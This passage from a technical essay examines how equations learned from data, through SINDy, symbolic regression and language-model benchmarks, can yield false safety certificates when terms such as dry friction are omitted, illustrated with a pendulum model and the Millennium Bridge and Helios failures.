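This calculation is harder in 48 dimensions than in two. Gutenkunst and colleagues recommend drawing a large sample of parameter sets that fit the data and computing the prediction for each. The region of parameter sets that fit was so narrow and curved that their random search had to keep adjusting the size and direction of its steps. Sampling estimates the uncertainty far better than the linear formula does, but a proof still requires enclosing the whole region.

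When the bound is too wide, the calculation also shows which measurement would narrow it. The tank's verifier needs to know the slower rate, and a second hour of minute-by-minute readings would be an inefficient way to find it. One reading at ten hours, with the same error of 0.01, would exclude most of the slow rates and lower the worst case at 20 hours from 20 per cent to about 2 per cent.

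## Where do the equations come from when no textbook supplies them?

The pendulum's equation comes from mechanics, and biologists had written down the growth-factor model before anyone fitted its 48 parameters. For many systems nobody has a complete set of equations, and software must search for one in the data. A verifier can use the resulting equations like any other mechanistic model. But their terms are now estimated along with their constants, and a confidence set for the constants doesn't include the uncertainty about the terms.

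### Regress, threshold, repeat

Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2015), in *Discovering governing equations from data*, introduced sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy. It assumes that the rate of change of each state variable is a sum of a few terms from a long list of candidates. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Record the state at many moments, and measure or estimate its rate of change.
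2. Build a library of candidate terms, such as powers and sines of the state variables, and calculate each one at every moment.
3. Regress the rate of change on all the candidates at once by least squares.
4. Set every coefficient smaller than a threshold λ to zero.
5. Repeat the regression with the surviving terms, and continue until no more drop out.

To choose λ, Brunton and colleagues suggest testing the equations on held-out data and looking for the point where extra terms stop adding much accuracy. They also recovered the dynamics of the vortices that form behind an obstacle in a flow, which had taken specialists nearly 30 years to work out.

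Suppose an engineer who knows no mechanics runs SINDy on the pendulum. The rod is 1 metre long, the mass is 1 kilogram and the friction coefficient is 0.2, so the true equation is

angular acceleration = −9.8 sin(angle) − 0.2 speed + torque + noise

The data are the 26 minutes of 60-degree swings from the earlier calculation, with the same noise. The engineer's library has six terms, and λ is 0.15.

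| Candidate term | True coefficient | Standard error in the first regression | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0.011 | Removed |
| sin(angle) | −9.8 | 0.004 | Kept |
| cos(angle) | 0 | 0.014 | Removed |
| Speed | −0.2 | 0.004 | Kept |
| Speed cubed | 0 | 0.0005 | Removed |
| Torque | 1 | 0.002 | Kept |

Every estimate is on the correct side of the threshold by more than ten standard errors, so the first pass removes the three false terms. The second regression changes nothing important, and the engineer ends up with the textbook equation.

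Now replace the sine and cosine with powers of the angle up to the fifth. A sine is approximately a sum of odd powers, and the fifth power's coefficient is only about 0.08, so the threshold usually removes it. What remains is

angular acceleration = −9.77 angle + 1.52 angle³ − 0.2 speed + torque

with the angle in radians. Below 60 degrees this differs from the true equation by at most 0.006 radians per second squared, a quarter of the error that the earlier calculation allowed. It would do perfectly well for certifying the 60-degree limit. Beyond 145 degrees, however, its gravity changes sign and drives the pendulum to ever larger angles.

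The choice of library matters more when the data come from smaller swings. If the test swings stay within 20 degrees for the same 26 minutes, the fit with the sine in its library still predicts gravity's pull at 60 degrees with a standard error of 0.009. With the polynomial library, the estimated coefficient of the fifth power has a standard error of 11, so its magnitude almost always exceeds the threshold by chance. The predicted pull at 60 degrees then has a standard error of 12, which is larger than the pull itself, 8.5.

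An engineer might avoid this by allowing only the first power of the angle. The resulting linear equation fits small swings well, and a minute of data would not be enough to detect its error. However, it overestimates the effect of gravity at steep angles. For a frictionless swing that passes the bottom at 3.2 radians per second, it predicts a peak of 59.0 degrees, but the real pendulum reaches 61.5 degrees.

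Nor is it safe to put every plausible term in the library. Adding the angle and its cube to the first library raises the standard error of the sine's coefficient from 0.004 to 5.7, because the three terms are almost interchangeable below 60 degrees. All three then survive about six times in seven. (The threshold depends on units as well. If the engineer records torque in millinewton metres, its coefficient is 0.001 and SINDy deletes the motor, unless the engineer rescales the columns first.)

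*Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) gives two conditions for SINDy to succeed: the engineer has measured the right state variables, and the library of candidate functions can express the true dynamics. Choosing such a library takes some of the knowledge that SINDy was supposed to replace. *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations* (2019) notes that the choice usually reflects what the modeller knows about the system, and that polynomials are common.

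Step 1 can also go wrong. Suppose a sensor reads only the angle, 100 times a second, with an error of 0.001 radians. Estimating acceleration from three successive readings turns that into an error of about 24.5 radians per second squared, two and a half times the largest acceleration gravity causes. Brunton and colleagues smooth the derivatives before the regression. Another remedy is to integrate the equation over short time windows, so that averages replace the noisy derivatives. *A toolkit for data-driven discovery of governing equations in high-noise regimes* (2021) describes this method as powerful.

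### Searching without a library

Symbolic regression builds formulas from basic operations instead of choosing from a fixed list. The most common method imitates evolution. The program stores each formula as a tree, with variables and constants at the tips and operations such as × and sin at the branching points. It starts with a population of random formulas, favours those that fit the data well without being too long, and makes new ones by altering operations and exchanging branches between trees. It repeats this selection and alteration for many generations. PySR, a widely used program of this kind, evolves several populations in parallel.

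*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods with their default settings on 1,000 secret formulas. PySR recovered 29 per cent, counting a formula as correct if it differed from the original only by a constant shift or scale. An older evolutionary program, gplearn, recovered 5 per cent, and the other four practically none. On a separate set of physics formulas, PySR was nearly perfect with up to three operations and almost always failed with more than 13. The pendulum's equation has six operations. More data and less noise helped, but the formula's complexity mattered most. Kahlmeyer and colleagues attribute the failures to the search being guided by numerical fit, which rewards formulas that fit the data well even when their structure is wrong.

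Language models can search for equations less blindly because they were trained on a great deal of scientific text. *STRIDE* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives a description of the problem and some earlier attempts, then proposes a formula with unspecified constants. Ordinary optimisation fits the constants, a program scores the result, and the best formulas go into the next prompt.

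A language model trained on textbooks may, however, reproduce an equation from memory instead of inferring it from the data. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this on 100 equations from Feynman's physics lectures, where the error dropped sharply within the first few attempts instead of falling gradually. The benchmark therefore avoids familiar forms. One part rearranges known laws to solve for a different variable, as when a formula for a pendulum's period is solved for its length. The other adds invented but plausible terms to known laws. The best methods got the form right for 31.5 per cent of the rearranged laws. With invented terms, the best results ranged from 9.9 per cent in physics to 28.1 per cent in materials science. The language models tested were small and are now old, but *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) also reports single-digit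 percentages across the methods it compares on this benchmark.

Newer models do much better on altered laws when they can choose their own experiments. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) changed the operations and exponents in 12 physical laws, for instance by making gravity fall off with a different power of distance. The model sets the inputs of a simulated experiment, reads the outputs and submits a law. OpenAI's GPT-5 found the correct form in 72.9 per cent of the tasks on average. It scored 92.4 per cent on slightly altered laws on their own, but 29.9 per cent on heavily altered laws inside a larger system, even though the prompt supplied the system's other equations. Small amounts of measurement noise sharply reduced accuracy. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) used the benchmark without added noise and ignored the values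 of constants when judging whether a law was correct. High scores under those rules are weak evidence that a model could produce a confidence set from real measurements.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, come closer to real conditions. They took 118 problems from current research and first tested whether 14 models could recite the best published formula from the variable names alone. All the models could in 11 problems, none could in 46, and some could in the other 61. For each problem, they then built a simulator using a new variant of a published law, with scatter based on the real data. OpenAI's GPT-6 scored 72.5 out of 100 for recovering the structure of these laws, 14 points more than GPT-5.5. However, a model earns 50 points on a problem for giving the published law without any of the new terms, so the score is not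 the percentage of laws recovered.

| Benchmark | Laws to find | Best system tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SRBench (Shojaee and colleagues) | Rearranged textbook laws | GPT-4o-mini in an evolutionary loop | 31.5% correct |
| LLM-SRBench (Shojaee and colleagues) | Known terms plus invented ones | Differs by field | 9.9% to 28.1% correct |
| ERBench (Kahlmeyer and colleagues) | 1,000 secret formulas | PySR | 29% correct |
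| NewtonBench (Zheng and colleagues) | Altered physical laws | GPT-5 | 72.9% correct |
| SciLaws-Bench (Huang and colleagues) | New variants of published laws | GPT-6 | 72.5 out of 100 for structure |

The scores are rising quickly, so the difficulty of recognising a correct law is the more durable finding for safety. Huang and colleagues also gave the models real data and rated each formula on how well it fit held-out measurements and whether it satisfied the scientific constraints of the problem. When two models' formulas differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also the more valid in only 53.6 per cent of comparisons, counting ties in validity as half. In one nuclear physics problem, the best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that doesn't exist. Weaker models often found formulas as good as those of the leading models but then submitted worse ones. An engineer who accepts an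 equation because it predicts held-out data well is relying on the same weak evidence that it is valid.

*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) combines a language model with Bayesian experiment design to build mechanistic models. It applies a more demanding test, scoring the models on their forecasts for interventions absent from the data. A safety guarantee needs this kind of accuracy because a controller intervenes in the system.

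### Deriving consequences and finding causes

AI systems are already excellent at a related task, deriving consequences from stated premises. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. Most of the problems are of this type. Deriving the pendulum's equation from a rigid rod, a point mass and friction proportional to speed is a much easier example.

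The one problem that no agent solved works in reverse. The agent is given a curve and must find a differential equation with at most five terms whose solution matches it. The reference answer uses fractional derivatives, which depend on the curve's whole past, and a term that depends on its value one time unit earlier. Chandra and colleagues grant that this stretches the meaning of "differential equation" and that other equations could fit the curve equally well. A single, somewhat unfair problem is weak evidence about what AI systems can't do. But however capable the solver, the curve still wouldn't determine a unique equation, and a safety engineer faces the same difficulty. A recording of a pendulum's swing doesn't show whether the pivot sticks at speeds the pendulum never reached. Skill at derivation can't settle that, so someone has to inspect the pivot or run another experiment.

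### What a verifier gains from a short equation

An equation found in data can still be much easier to verify than a neural network, because a verifier can manipulate its terms directly. Take the pendulum with its motor off and no noise, and define

E = ½ speed² + a (1 − cos(angle))

where a is the coefficient of the sine and b that of friction. Differentiating E and substituting the equation of motion leaves −b speed², so E can never grow if b is zero or positive. At 60 degrees E is at least a/2. A pendulum that passes the bottom with a squared speed below a therefore never reaches 60 degrees. At 3 radians per second this proves safety for every a above 9, which is the same limit on the rod's length as in the earlier frictionless calculation, but now holds whatever the friction. A few lines of algebra thus cover infinitely many parameter values, without dividing the confidence set into boxes.

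The polynomial version has a similar certificate, with powers of the angle in place of the cosine. Software can search for such functions by requiring certain polynomials to be sums of squares, since a sum of squares is never negative. A short equation also makes reachable states easier to enclose, because each term has simple interval bounds. Between 50 and 60 degrees, for example, gravity's pull lies between 7.5 and 8.5. Interval bounds can also be computed for a large neural network, but each layer tends to loosen them. A satisfiability solver can check a certificate by searching for a counterexample, such as a state and a parameter value in the confidence set at which E increases. If it proves that there is none, the certificate holds. For polynomials, such questions are always decidable in principle, though the computation required grows steeply with the number of variables. Solvers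 that handle sines usually work only to within a small numerical tolerance.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe one system, AI-Hilbert, that verifies an equation while discovering it. AI-Hilbert writes both the background theory and the unknown law as polynomials. It then looks for a law that fits the data and follows as closely as possible from the theory, and can produce a machine-checkable certificate of the derivation. This guards against formulas that fit by accident. The certificate proves only that the law follows from the assumed theory, so a safety proof about the states a system can reach would still be a separate step.

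### The cost of choosing terms from the data

The usual confidence set after a SINDy run treats the surviving terms as if they had been known in advance. Suppose a steady draught adds a constant 0.15 to the pendulum's acceleration, exactly the threshold. In half of all data sets the estimate falls below 0.15, so SINDy deletes the term and the confidence set implies that the draught is exactly zero. In the other half the term survives, and its 95 per cent interval contains the true value 95 per cent of the time. The overall coverage is therefore 47.5 per cent, and more data doesn't improve it. If the draught adds 0.10 instead, coverage falls towards zero as data accumulate, because SINDy deletes the term more often.

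Selecting terms can also exaggerate their estimated coefficients. If an engineer tries 100 irrelevant terms and keeps those whose 95 per cent intervals exclude zero, about five will remain. All of their intervals will be wrong, because the true coefficients are zero.

Choosing the terms with one set of runs and computing the confidence set from another removes the exaggeration. The two sets should not share a run, because two halves of one swing are not independent. Using half the data for each task makes the confidence set about 1.4 times as wide. Splitting the data also doesn't restore a term that was dropped during selection. If the draught was dropped, the confidence set computed from the second half would still put it at zero, although the residuals would have a non-zero average that a test could detect.

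Ensemble versions of SINDy repeat the procedure on many random resamples of the data and count how often each term is kept. A draught of 0.15 would be kept in some resamples and dropped in others, so the engineer would see that the choice is fragile. With plenty of data, though, a draught of 0.10 would be dropped in nearly all of them, so the counts can show that a choice is stable even when it is wrong.

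Bayesian versions replace the threshold with probabilities. *Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) uses priors that favour coefficients near zero but allow a few large ones, so a doubtful term keeps a range of values instead of disappearing. In symbolic regression, the prior can cover whole formulas. Kahlmeyer and colleagues mention a prior learned from formulas on Wikipedia, and it presumably favours the kinds of law that people have already written down. The resulting intervals include the uncertainty about which terms belong in the equations. But their stated probability matches the actual coverage only on average over systems drawn from the prior, while a certificate concerns one particular system.

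With a small library, it may be best to keep every term. The engineer can compute a joint confidence set for the coefficients of all six terms in the first library. By the same regression bound as before, reaching the same accuracy takes about 66 minutes of 60-degree swings instead of 26. That is a modest amount of extra data for a set whose coverage doesn't depend on a threshold. The amount becomes impractical when the library is large, when its terms are nearly interchangeable, or when the prediction lies far outside the data, as it did with the 20-degree swings. The engineer can then keep several candidate equations and require the guarantee to hold for all of them.

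Thresholding provably finds the right terms on the first pass if the error in every false term is below λ and the error in every true term is smaller than the gap between its coefficient and λ. If every true coefficient exceeds λ, both conditions hold with high probability once the run is long enough. This follows from a theorem by Musavi and colleagues that bounds the error of least squares with a known list of smooth features. Brunton and colleagues also appeal to compressed sensing theory, which guarantees the recovery of sparse solutions from relatively few measurements. But those guarantees generally require that the candidate terms not be too similar, and the angle and its sine are nearly identical in small swings.

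Both results also assume that the library contains the true terms. If the pivot sticks at low speed and no candidate term describes sticking, the regression still returns an equation, built from the listed terms that best approximate the effect of sticking in the recorded swings. Musavi and colleagues' theorem also requires exact measurements of the state, because sensor errors distort the library's columns and can bias the coefficients no matter how long the run is.

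## What happens to a guarantee when the equations leave something out?

An equation that omits one of the forces on the pendulum can fit the recorded swings well, but a verifier that relies on it may prove something false about motions that weren't recorded.

### Dry friction left out

So far the pendulum has had only viscous friction, which is proportional to speed. A real pivot also has dry friction, which opposes the motion with the same strength at every speed. Leaving it out is an ordinary mistake. Rizcallah (2019), in *Revisiting the Coulomb-Damped Harmonic Oscillator*, notes that virtually all introductory treatments of oscillation use viscous friction alone because it keeps the mathematics simple. Suppose the true motion is

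angular acceleration = −a sin(angle) − b speed − f sign(speed) + d torque + noise

where sign(speed) is 1 or −1 depending on the direction, and f is the deceleration that dry friction causes. The engineer fits the equation without the f term.

Let the speeds v in the data be spread evenly between −w and w, and let both kinds of friction be uncorrelated with the gravity and torque terms. With enough data, least squares settles on the viscous coefficient β for which βv is closest, in mean square, to the true braking bv + f sign(v):

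β = b + f × (average of |v|) / (average of v²) = b + f × (w/2) / (w²/3) = b + 1.5f/w

The error in β, 1.5f/w, is largest when the test swings are slow. If they reach only 0.4 radians per second, the fitted β is b + 3.75f. At 4 radians per second, the fitted model predicts braking of 4b + 15f, but the true braking is 4b + f. The table gives the numbers for b = 0.2 and f = 0.3, where the true braking at 4 radians per second is 1.1.

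| Top speed in the data (rad/s) | Fitted viscous coefficient | Predicted braking at 4 rad/s (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.45 | 9.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.325 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 1.25 |

A 1-metre pendulum passes the bottom at 4 radians per second with its motor off, and the verifier must decide whether it will stop before 60 degrees. The model from the 0.4 data predicts a peak of 56 degrees. After 26 minutes of data, the confidence set is so small that every value in it gives a peak below 60 degrees, so the verifier issues a certificate. The real pendulum is still moving at 2 radians per second when it reaches 60 degrees, and it peaks beyond 72.

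The same incomplete equation predicts that peak to within half a degree when fitted to data at speeds up to 4 radians per second, because those data include the speeds that the claim is about.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that a system stays safe even if the truth lies outside the model's uncertainty set, as long as the model is pessimistic about safety. But whether a model is pessimistic depends on the property being guaranteed. The model from the fast data underestimates friction at low speed, so it is pessimistic about whether a slow swing will stop but optimistic about whether a weak motor can keep the pendulum moving.

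Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues found a comparable gap for a self-balancing one-wheeled board in *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (2026). A simple force model, which assumes that shifting the weight brakes the board directly, predicts that the board stops from 0.35 metres per second within 0.13 metres. A model that includes the slow travel of the weight and an assumed lag in the board's own balance controller predicts 0.53 metres. They also simulated 500 boards whose turns depend on friction at the tyre. A controller that ignored this friction broke the safety limits in 20.4 per cent of missions, compared with 1.8 per cent for one that allowed for friction and for uncertainty about it.

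### What the estimate converges to

The econometrician Halbert White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, gave the general theory, building on earlier work by Berk and Huber. Even when no parameter value makes the model correct, the maximum-likelihood estimate normally converges to a definite limit. This limit, the *pseudo-true parameter*, is the value of θ that minimises

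E[ log p(y) − log p_θ(y) ]

where p is the true distribution of the data, p_θ is the model's, and E is an average over the true one. The quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the model describes the data. With normal noise of fixed size, minimising it means minimising the average squared prediction error, as in the pendulum's regression. The theory extends to records in which each measurement depends on earlier ones, which Shalizi describes in a review of White's later book.

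The limit depends partly on how an engineer collects the data, because the average is over those data. Csáji, Campi and Weyer give an example in their paper on sign-perturbed sums, a method that tests a parameter value by flipping the signs of its residuals. In their simulated system, the output depends on the last three inputs with coefficients 0.7, 0.3 and 0.21, but the model includes only the first two. Each input is 0.75 times the previous one plus fresh noise. The estimate of the second coefficient therefore includes 0.75 × 0.21 from the missing third input and converges to 0.4575 instead of 0.3. With independent inputs, it would have converged to 0.3 even though the model still omitted the third input.

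An experimenter who controls the input can sometimes exploit this. *Non-asymptotic confidence regions for model parameters in the presence of unmodelled dynamics* (Campi, Ko and Weyer, 2009) constructs valid confidence regions for some parameters of an incomplete model, provided the input is suitably random. This does not separate the two kinds of friction on the pendulum, because dry friction always acts in the same direction as viscous friction, even when the motor's torque is random. And even with a correct value of b, the model would still leave out f.

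### More data, less coverage

The usual 95 per cent interval for the viscous coefficient has a width proportional to 1/√N for N samples, but its centre approaches b + 1.5f/w. Once the width is small compared with 1.5f/w, the interval almost never contains b. If dry friction is a tenth as strong as before (f = 0.03) and the noise and sampling rate are unchanged, the interval contains b in 87 per cent of cases after ten seconds of data, 48 per cent after one minute and less than 1 per cent after five minutes.

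The sandwich formula corrects the standard errors of misspecified models, but it gives valid intervals for the pseudo-true parameter and so does not restore this coverage. In simulations with deliberately wrong models, *Scalable likelihood-based inference for limited dependent variable models* (2026) finds that such intervals contain the pseudo-true values about 95 per cent of the time. White warns in his abstract that the limit may or may not be the quantity of interest. It may be good enough for a prediction under the conditions of the original data, but a verifier that extrapolates to faster swings needs the real b and f.

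Exact methods don't help either. In the example with the missing third input, Csáji and colleagues ran a million simulations with 25 data points each, and the 95 per cent region contained the wrong limit 95.09 per cent of the time. They call this robustness. Carè, Campi and colleagues, including Csáji and Weyer, take a less favourable view in *Facing undermodelling in Sign-Perturbed-Sums system identification* (2021). They prove that under mild conditions the region shrinks onto the limit of the least-squares estimate whether or not the model is right, and warn that someone might use such a region to design a controller. An empty region would reveal the problem, but the region is never empty because it always contains the least-squares estimate.

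### Looking for the missing term in the residuals

The part of the dry friction that viscous friction can't imitate stays in the residuals. For positive speeds, the average residual is

f × (1.5v/w − 1)

which rises from −f near zero speed to +f/2 at the top speed. An engineer who sorts the residuals by speed and averages them in groups would see this slope, and the jump from +f to −f as the speed passes through zero. A formal test adds sign(speed) to the regression and asks whether its coefficient differs from zero by more than chance allows. With f = 0.3, about seven seconds of data put the coefficient four standard errors from zero.

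Weaker friction can reduce coverage before a test detects it. With f = 0.03, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate detects the dry friction only 21 per cent of the time after one minute, when coverage has already fallen to 48 per cent. After five minutes, the test detects it 74 per cent of the time, but by then the interval is almost always wrong.

*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) explains why a model can pass the test even when its parameter estimates are biased. It splits the model's error into a part that the parameters can absorb, which biases the estimates without affecting the fit, and a part that they can't, which worsens the fit without causing bias. For the pendulum, the viscous term absorbs three quarters of the mean square of the dry friction, leaving one quarter to detect.

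Andrews and colleagues propose an interval that widens as the fit gets worse. It has the right coverage on average if the model's errors are equally likely to point in any direction. Dry friction does not meet that condition. If the engineer averages the braking in 20 equal bands of speed up to 0.4 radians per second, with f = 0.3 and the noise averaged out, their formula gives an interval from 1.01 to 1.64 for the viscous coefficient, whose true value is 0.2.

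Carè and colleagues build a test into the confidence region itself. Their modified version of sign-perturbed sums multiplies the residuals by some extra features as well as those in the model. If an extra feature is correlated with what the model omits, no parameter value can make that correlation vanish, and with enough data the method rejects them all. They simulated a system with two coefficients and fitted a model with one. From 50 data points, the 80 per cent region was empty in all but 14 of 10,000 runs. When the model was correct, the region contained the true parameters in 80.1 per cent of runs, so the extra check did not spoil the coverage. The proof of detection requires at least one extra feature to explain part of the residual. For the pendulum the natural choice is sign(speed), which only an engineer who already suspects dry friction would think of, although the cube of the speed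 would also pick up some of it. (As with the original method, the proofs assume inputs that don't depend on the noise.)

### When no parameter value is left

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker's method, which intersects constraints on the shared parameters, can also produce an empty region. Suppose one transition has probability θ and another has probability 1 − θ. If the data put the first between 0.4 and 0.5 and the second between 0.2 and 0.3, then θ must be at most 0.5 and at least 0.7, so no value of θ satisfies both constraints.

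If the formulas are right, the true parameters satisfy every constraint with probability at least 1 − δ, so the region is empty with probability at most δ. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore treat an empty region as evidence against the model at significance level δ, which was 0.001 in their experiments. They suggest falling back on the separate intervals, which do not rely on the shared parameters and always allow at least one model. This fallback is sound, but the resulting guarantee can be too weak to be useful, as it was on the Mars rover benchmark.

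A non-empty region is weaker evidence for the model. With little data the intervals are wide, and even badly wrong formulas can satisfy them all. Worse, a region may shrink as the misfit grows, until it disappears. Andrews and colleagues prove this for regions computed by assuming a fixed limit on the model's total error. The larger the visible error in the fit, the less of that limit is left for varying the parameters.

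The same problem occurs when the set-membership method that limits the average squared residual is applied to the pendulum. With 10,000 samples, speeds up to 0.4 and noise of exactly the expected average size, the set for the viscous coefficient changes as follows.

| Dry friction f (rad/s²) | Set for the viscous coefficient (true value 0.2) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 ± 1.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.325 ± 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.075 ± 0.49 |
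| 0.55 | Empty |

With f = 0.5, the confidence set is less than half as wide as it would be without dry friction, and an engineer could mistake this narrowness for precision. It is therefore worth comparing a confidence set's width with the width expected before seeing the data.

### Effects that the data do not contain

Every test of this kind has a limit that more data can't remove. Suppose a test rejects correct equations at most 5 per cent of the time. If the incomplete equations, with some choice of parameters, give exactly the same distribution of measurements as the real system in the experiment performed, the test will detect the omitted effect at most 5 per cent of the time, however long the experiment runs, because its result depends only on the measurements. The same argument applies to an empty region.

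A good fit can hide an omitted term when another term has exactly the same effect. If a motor moves the pendulum back and forth at exactly 0.4 radians per second, dry friction f has the same effect as extra viscous friction of f/0.4. For f = 0.3, the fitted viscous coefficient is 0.95, and the residuals contain only noise. Varying the speed would distinguish the two kinds of friction.

An effect may also be missing from the equations because the experiment never triggers it. Suppose the engineer has included dry friction, but above 1 radian per second a film of lubricant forms in the pivot and eliminates that friction. For data from speeds below 0.4 radians per second, the equation is exactly right, and the confidence set has its full coverage for both friction coefficients. At 4 radians per second, the true braking is 0.8, but the model predicts 1.1. No analysis of the slow data could reveal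 this difference. The designed experiments on the growth-factor model exposed its missing binding steps because they created conditions that the earlier experiments had not.

Andrews and colleagues state that data can put a lower limit on a model's error, but never an upper limit. An upper limit has to come from outside the data, for instance from knowledge of how the pivot was made.

### A probability of error at each step

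The (1 − ε)ⁿ formula of Dalrymple and colleagues seems to avoid this difficulty by treating the model's error as one more probability, with a value of at most ε at each of n steps. They give it in a footnote as a very simple example of how a guarantee can account for uncertainty about the model.

The formula needs ε to limit the chance of an error at each step given that none has happened before, not just the overall chance at each step. Suppose every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, equally likely to occur at any step. The overall chance of an error at each step is then 0.001, and the formula gives a 37 per cent chance of a run without errors, when the true chance is zero. The weaker bound 1 − nε always holds, and it is zero here. For small nε the two bounds nearly agree.

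Errors from a missing term follow the opposite pattern, because they have a common cause. If an engineer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the pivot has dry friction and is sure that the equation is otherwise right, the engineer can be 95 per cent confident in the certificate as far as the equation is concerned, whether the run has ten steps or ten thousand. Raising 0.95 to the thousandth power for a thousand-step run would give practically zero, but that calculation wrongly treats the steps as independent.

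If the missing term is certainly there, ε has to measure how much it changes the next state. The formula becomes a theorem if ε is defined, for example, using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the model and its probability in reality. If this distance is at most ε wherever the controller could take the system, a real run and a simulated one can be paired so that they agree at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. For the pendulum with f = 0.3, fitted at speeds up to 0.4, the distance averages about 0.05 over the data and rises to 0.96 at 4 radians per second. An ε measured on slow swings is therefore far too low for fast ones. Even an ε of 0.05 reduces the guarantee to only 8 per cent over half a second, or 50 steps. The formula treats every small discrepancy as a total failure of the model, so the guarantee is too pessimistic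 even where the fitted equation is nearly right. Bounding the size of the omitted force gives a much tighter guarantee.

Testing could supply an ε in some cases. If 156,000 independent test steps contained no errors, ε would be below about 0.00002 with 95 per cent confidence, and a run of 1,000 similar steps would have a guarantee of 98 per cent. But the future steps must resemble the tested ones, and someone must be able to recognise an error. The pendulum meets neither condition. The certificate concerns a swing ten times faster than any in the data, and the noise in one measurement of acceleration is more than three times as large as the dry friction, so no single step reveals the friction.

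The remaining source is expert judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this sort of objection by saying that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is fair for assumptions someone has written down, but experts can't write down a force they haven't thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires a guaranteed safe system to model every effect relevant to the specification, so the pendulum's certificate would not qualify, though neither the engineer nor the verifier could tell.

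Their advice to record where a model applies, and to monitor this while the system runs, is more useful in practice. If the data stop at 0.4 radians per second, a monitor can block a swing at 4. The engineer can then extend the range in stages. At 0.8 radians per second the fitted model overestimates braking by 0.6 radians per second squared, and about 45 measurements near that speed would put the error four standard errors from zero. A swing that fast stays below 15 degrees, so the test is safe if the equation is even roughly right. At each new stage, the engineer still has to trust the equation a little beyond the speeds already tested.

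## Which engineering failures came from physics missing from the model?

Accident investigations describe real models that left out physics, as the pendulum model left out friction. Sometimes the designers didn't know about the missing effect. More often they knew about it but judged it too small or too brief to matter. In those cases, a verifier could allow for the effect by assuming a more cautious bound.

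### Walkers on the Millennium Bridge

London's Millennium Bridge, a shallow suspension footbridge over the Thames, opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later. With up to 2,000 people on it, the deck swayed so far sideways that many had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. Tony Fitzpatrick and Roger Ridsdill Smith of Arup, the engineering firm that designed the bridge, explain the cause and the repair in Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*.

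The design calculations were right about vertical movement, which stayed within the predicted limits. The designers had also allowed for sideways forces from footsteps, but they had not expected these forces to grow as the deck moved. Arup measured the effect after the closure, using moving platforms in two university laboratories and then crowds on the bridge itself. The average sideways force from one walker turned out to be

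F = KV

where V is the deck's sideways velocity and K is a constant. If c is the damping of the structure itself, the sideways motion of a span carrying N walkers is therefore roughly

mass × acceleration + (c − NK) × velocity + stiffness × displacement = 0

Each walker cancels a little of the damping. If the number of walkers, N, is below c/K, any sway dies out. Above c/K, the sway grows until people can no longer walk normally.

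A crowd just below the critical number hardly moves the deck, so years of quiet use would have given no warning. Engineers could in principle find the threshold without reaching it, by pushing the deck sideways while people walk across it and timing how quickly the sway dies away. If 100 walkers halve the damping, 200 will remove it. But engineers would run that test only if they already suspected that walkers affect the damping.

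Arup calculated that a crowd of two people per square metre would require damping of more than 20 per cent of critical in the centre span. Critical damping is the level at which a displaced span returns to rest without swinging back and forth. The damping needed is proportional to crowd size, so the opening-day peak of 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre required roughly 13 to 15 per cent. By the same rule, a span with only 1 per cent damping would begin to sway with about one person per ten square metres.

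Arup added 37 fluid dampers, which work like a car's shock absorbers. The alternative, raising the span's lowest frequency from 0.49 cycles per second to above 1.3, beyond the range that walkers excite, would have required making the span more than ten times as stiff. The bridge reopened in February 2002.

This is the clearest case of omitted physics described here, although the effect was not new. Demonstrators had made the Auckland Harbour Bridge sway in 1975. Such incidents were not widely known, and Arup found no published account that quantified the force. Designers can now include it from the start, using methods such as those in Low and Burnton's *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*.

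The cause of the force is still in dispute. Arup argued that people find it more comfortable to walk in step with a moving deck, so their pushes arrive in time with its sway. But *Lateral excitation of bridges by balancing pedestrians* notes that some later measurements on bridges found no sign of synchronised walking when the swaying began, and instead models each walker as an inverted pendulum that keeps its balance by choosing where to put its feet. *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* rejects Arup's explanation and calls it potentially dangerous as a basis for design. Walkers sway from side to side about once a second. To match a bridge with a frequency of 0.4 cycles per second, they would have to slow their steps by a factor of 2.5, which is unlikely, so a designer who believed in synchronisation might conclude that such a bridge needs no precautions.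 But Arup's own tests found no lower limit on the frequencies affected. The dampers work whichever explanation is right, because Arup sized them from forces measured on the bridge, but extrapolating to a different bridge requires the right mechanism.

### Helios and the bent wing

Helios was a remotely piloted flying wing, 75 metres across, built by AeroVironment for NASA. In 2001 it set an altitude record on solar power. Engineers then added a hydrogen fuel-cell system so that it could also fly through the night. This placed 236 kilograms at the centre of the wing and a 75-kilogram tank towards each tip. The total weight rose from 719 to 1,052 kilograms, but the structure stayed much the same. On 26 June 2003, half an hour into its second high-altitude mission in this form, Helios broke up over the Pacific. The official report is Noll, Brown and colleagues (2004), *Investigation of the Helios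 Prototype Aircraft Mishap*.

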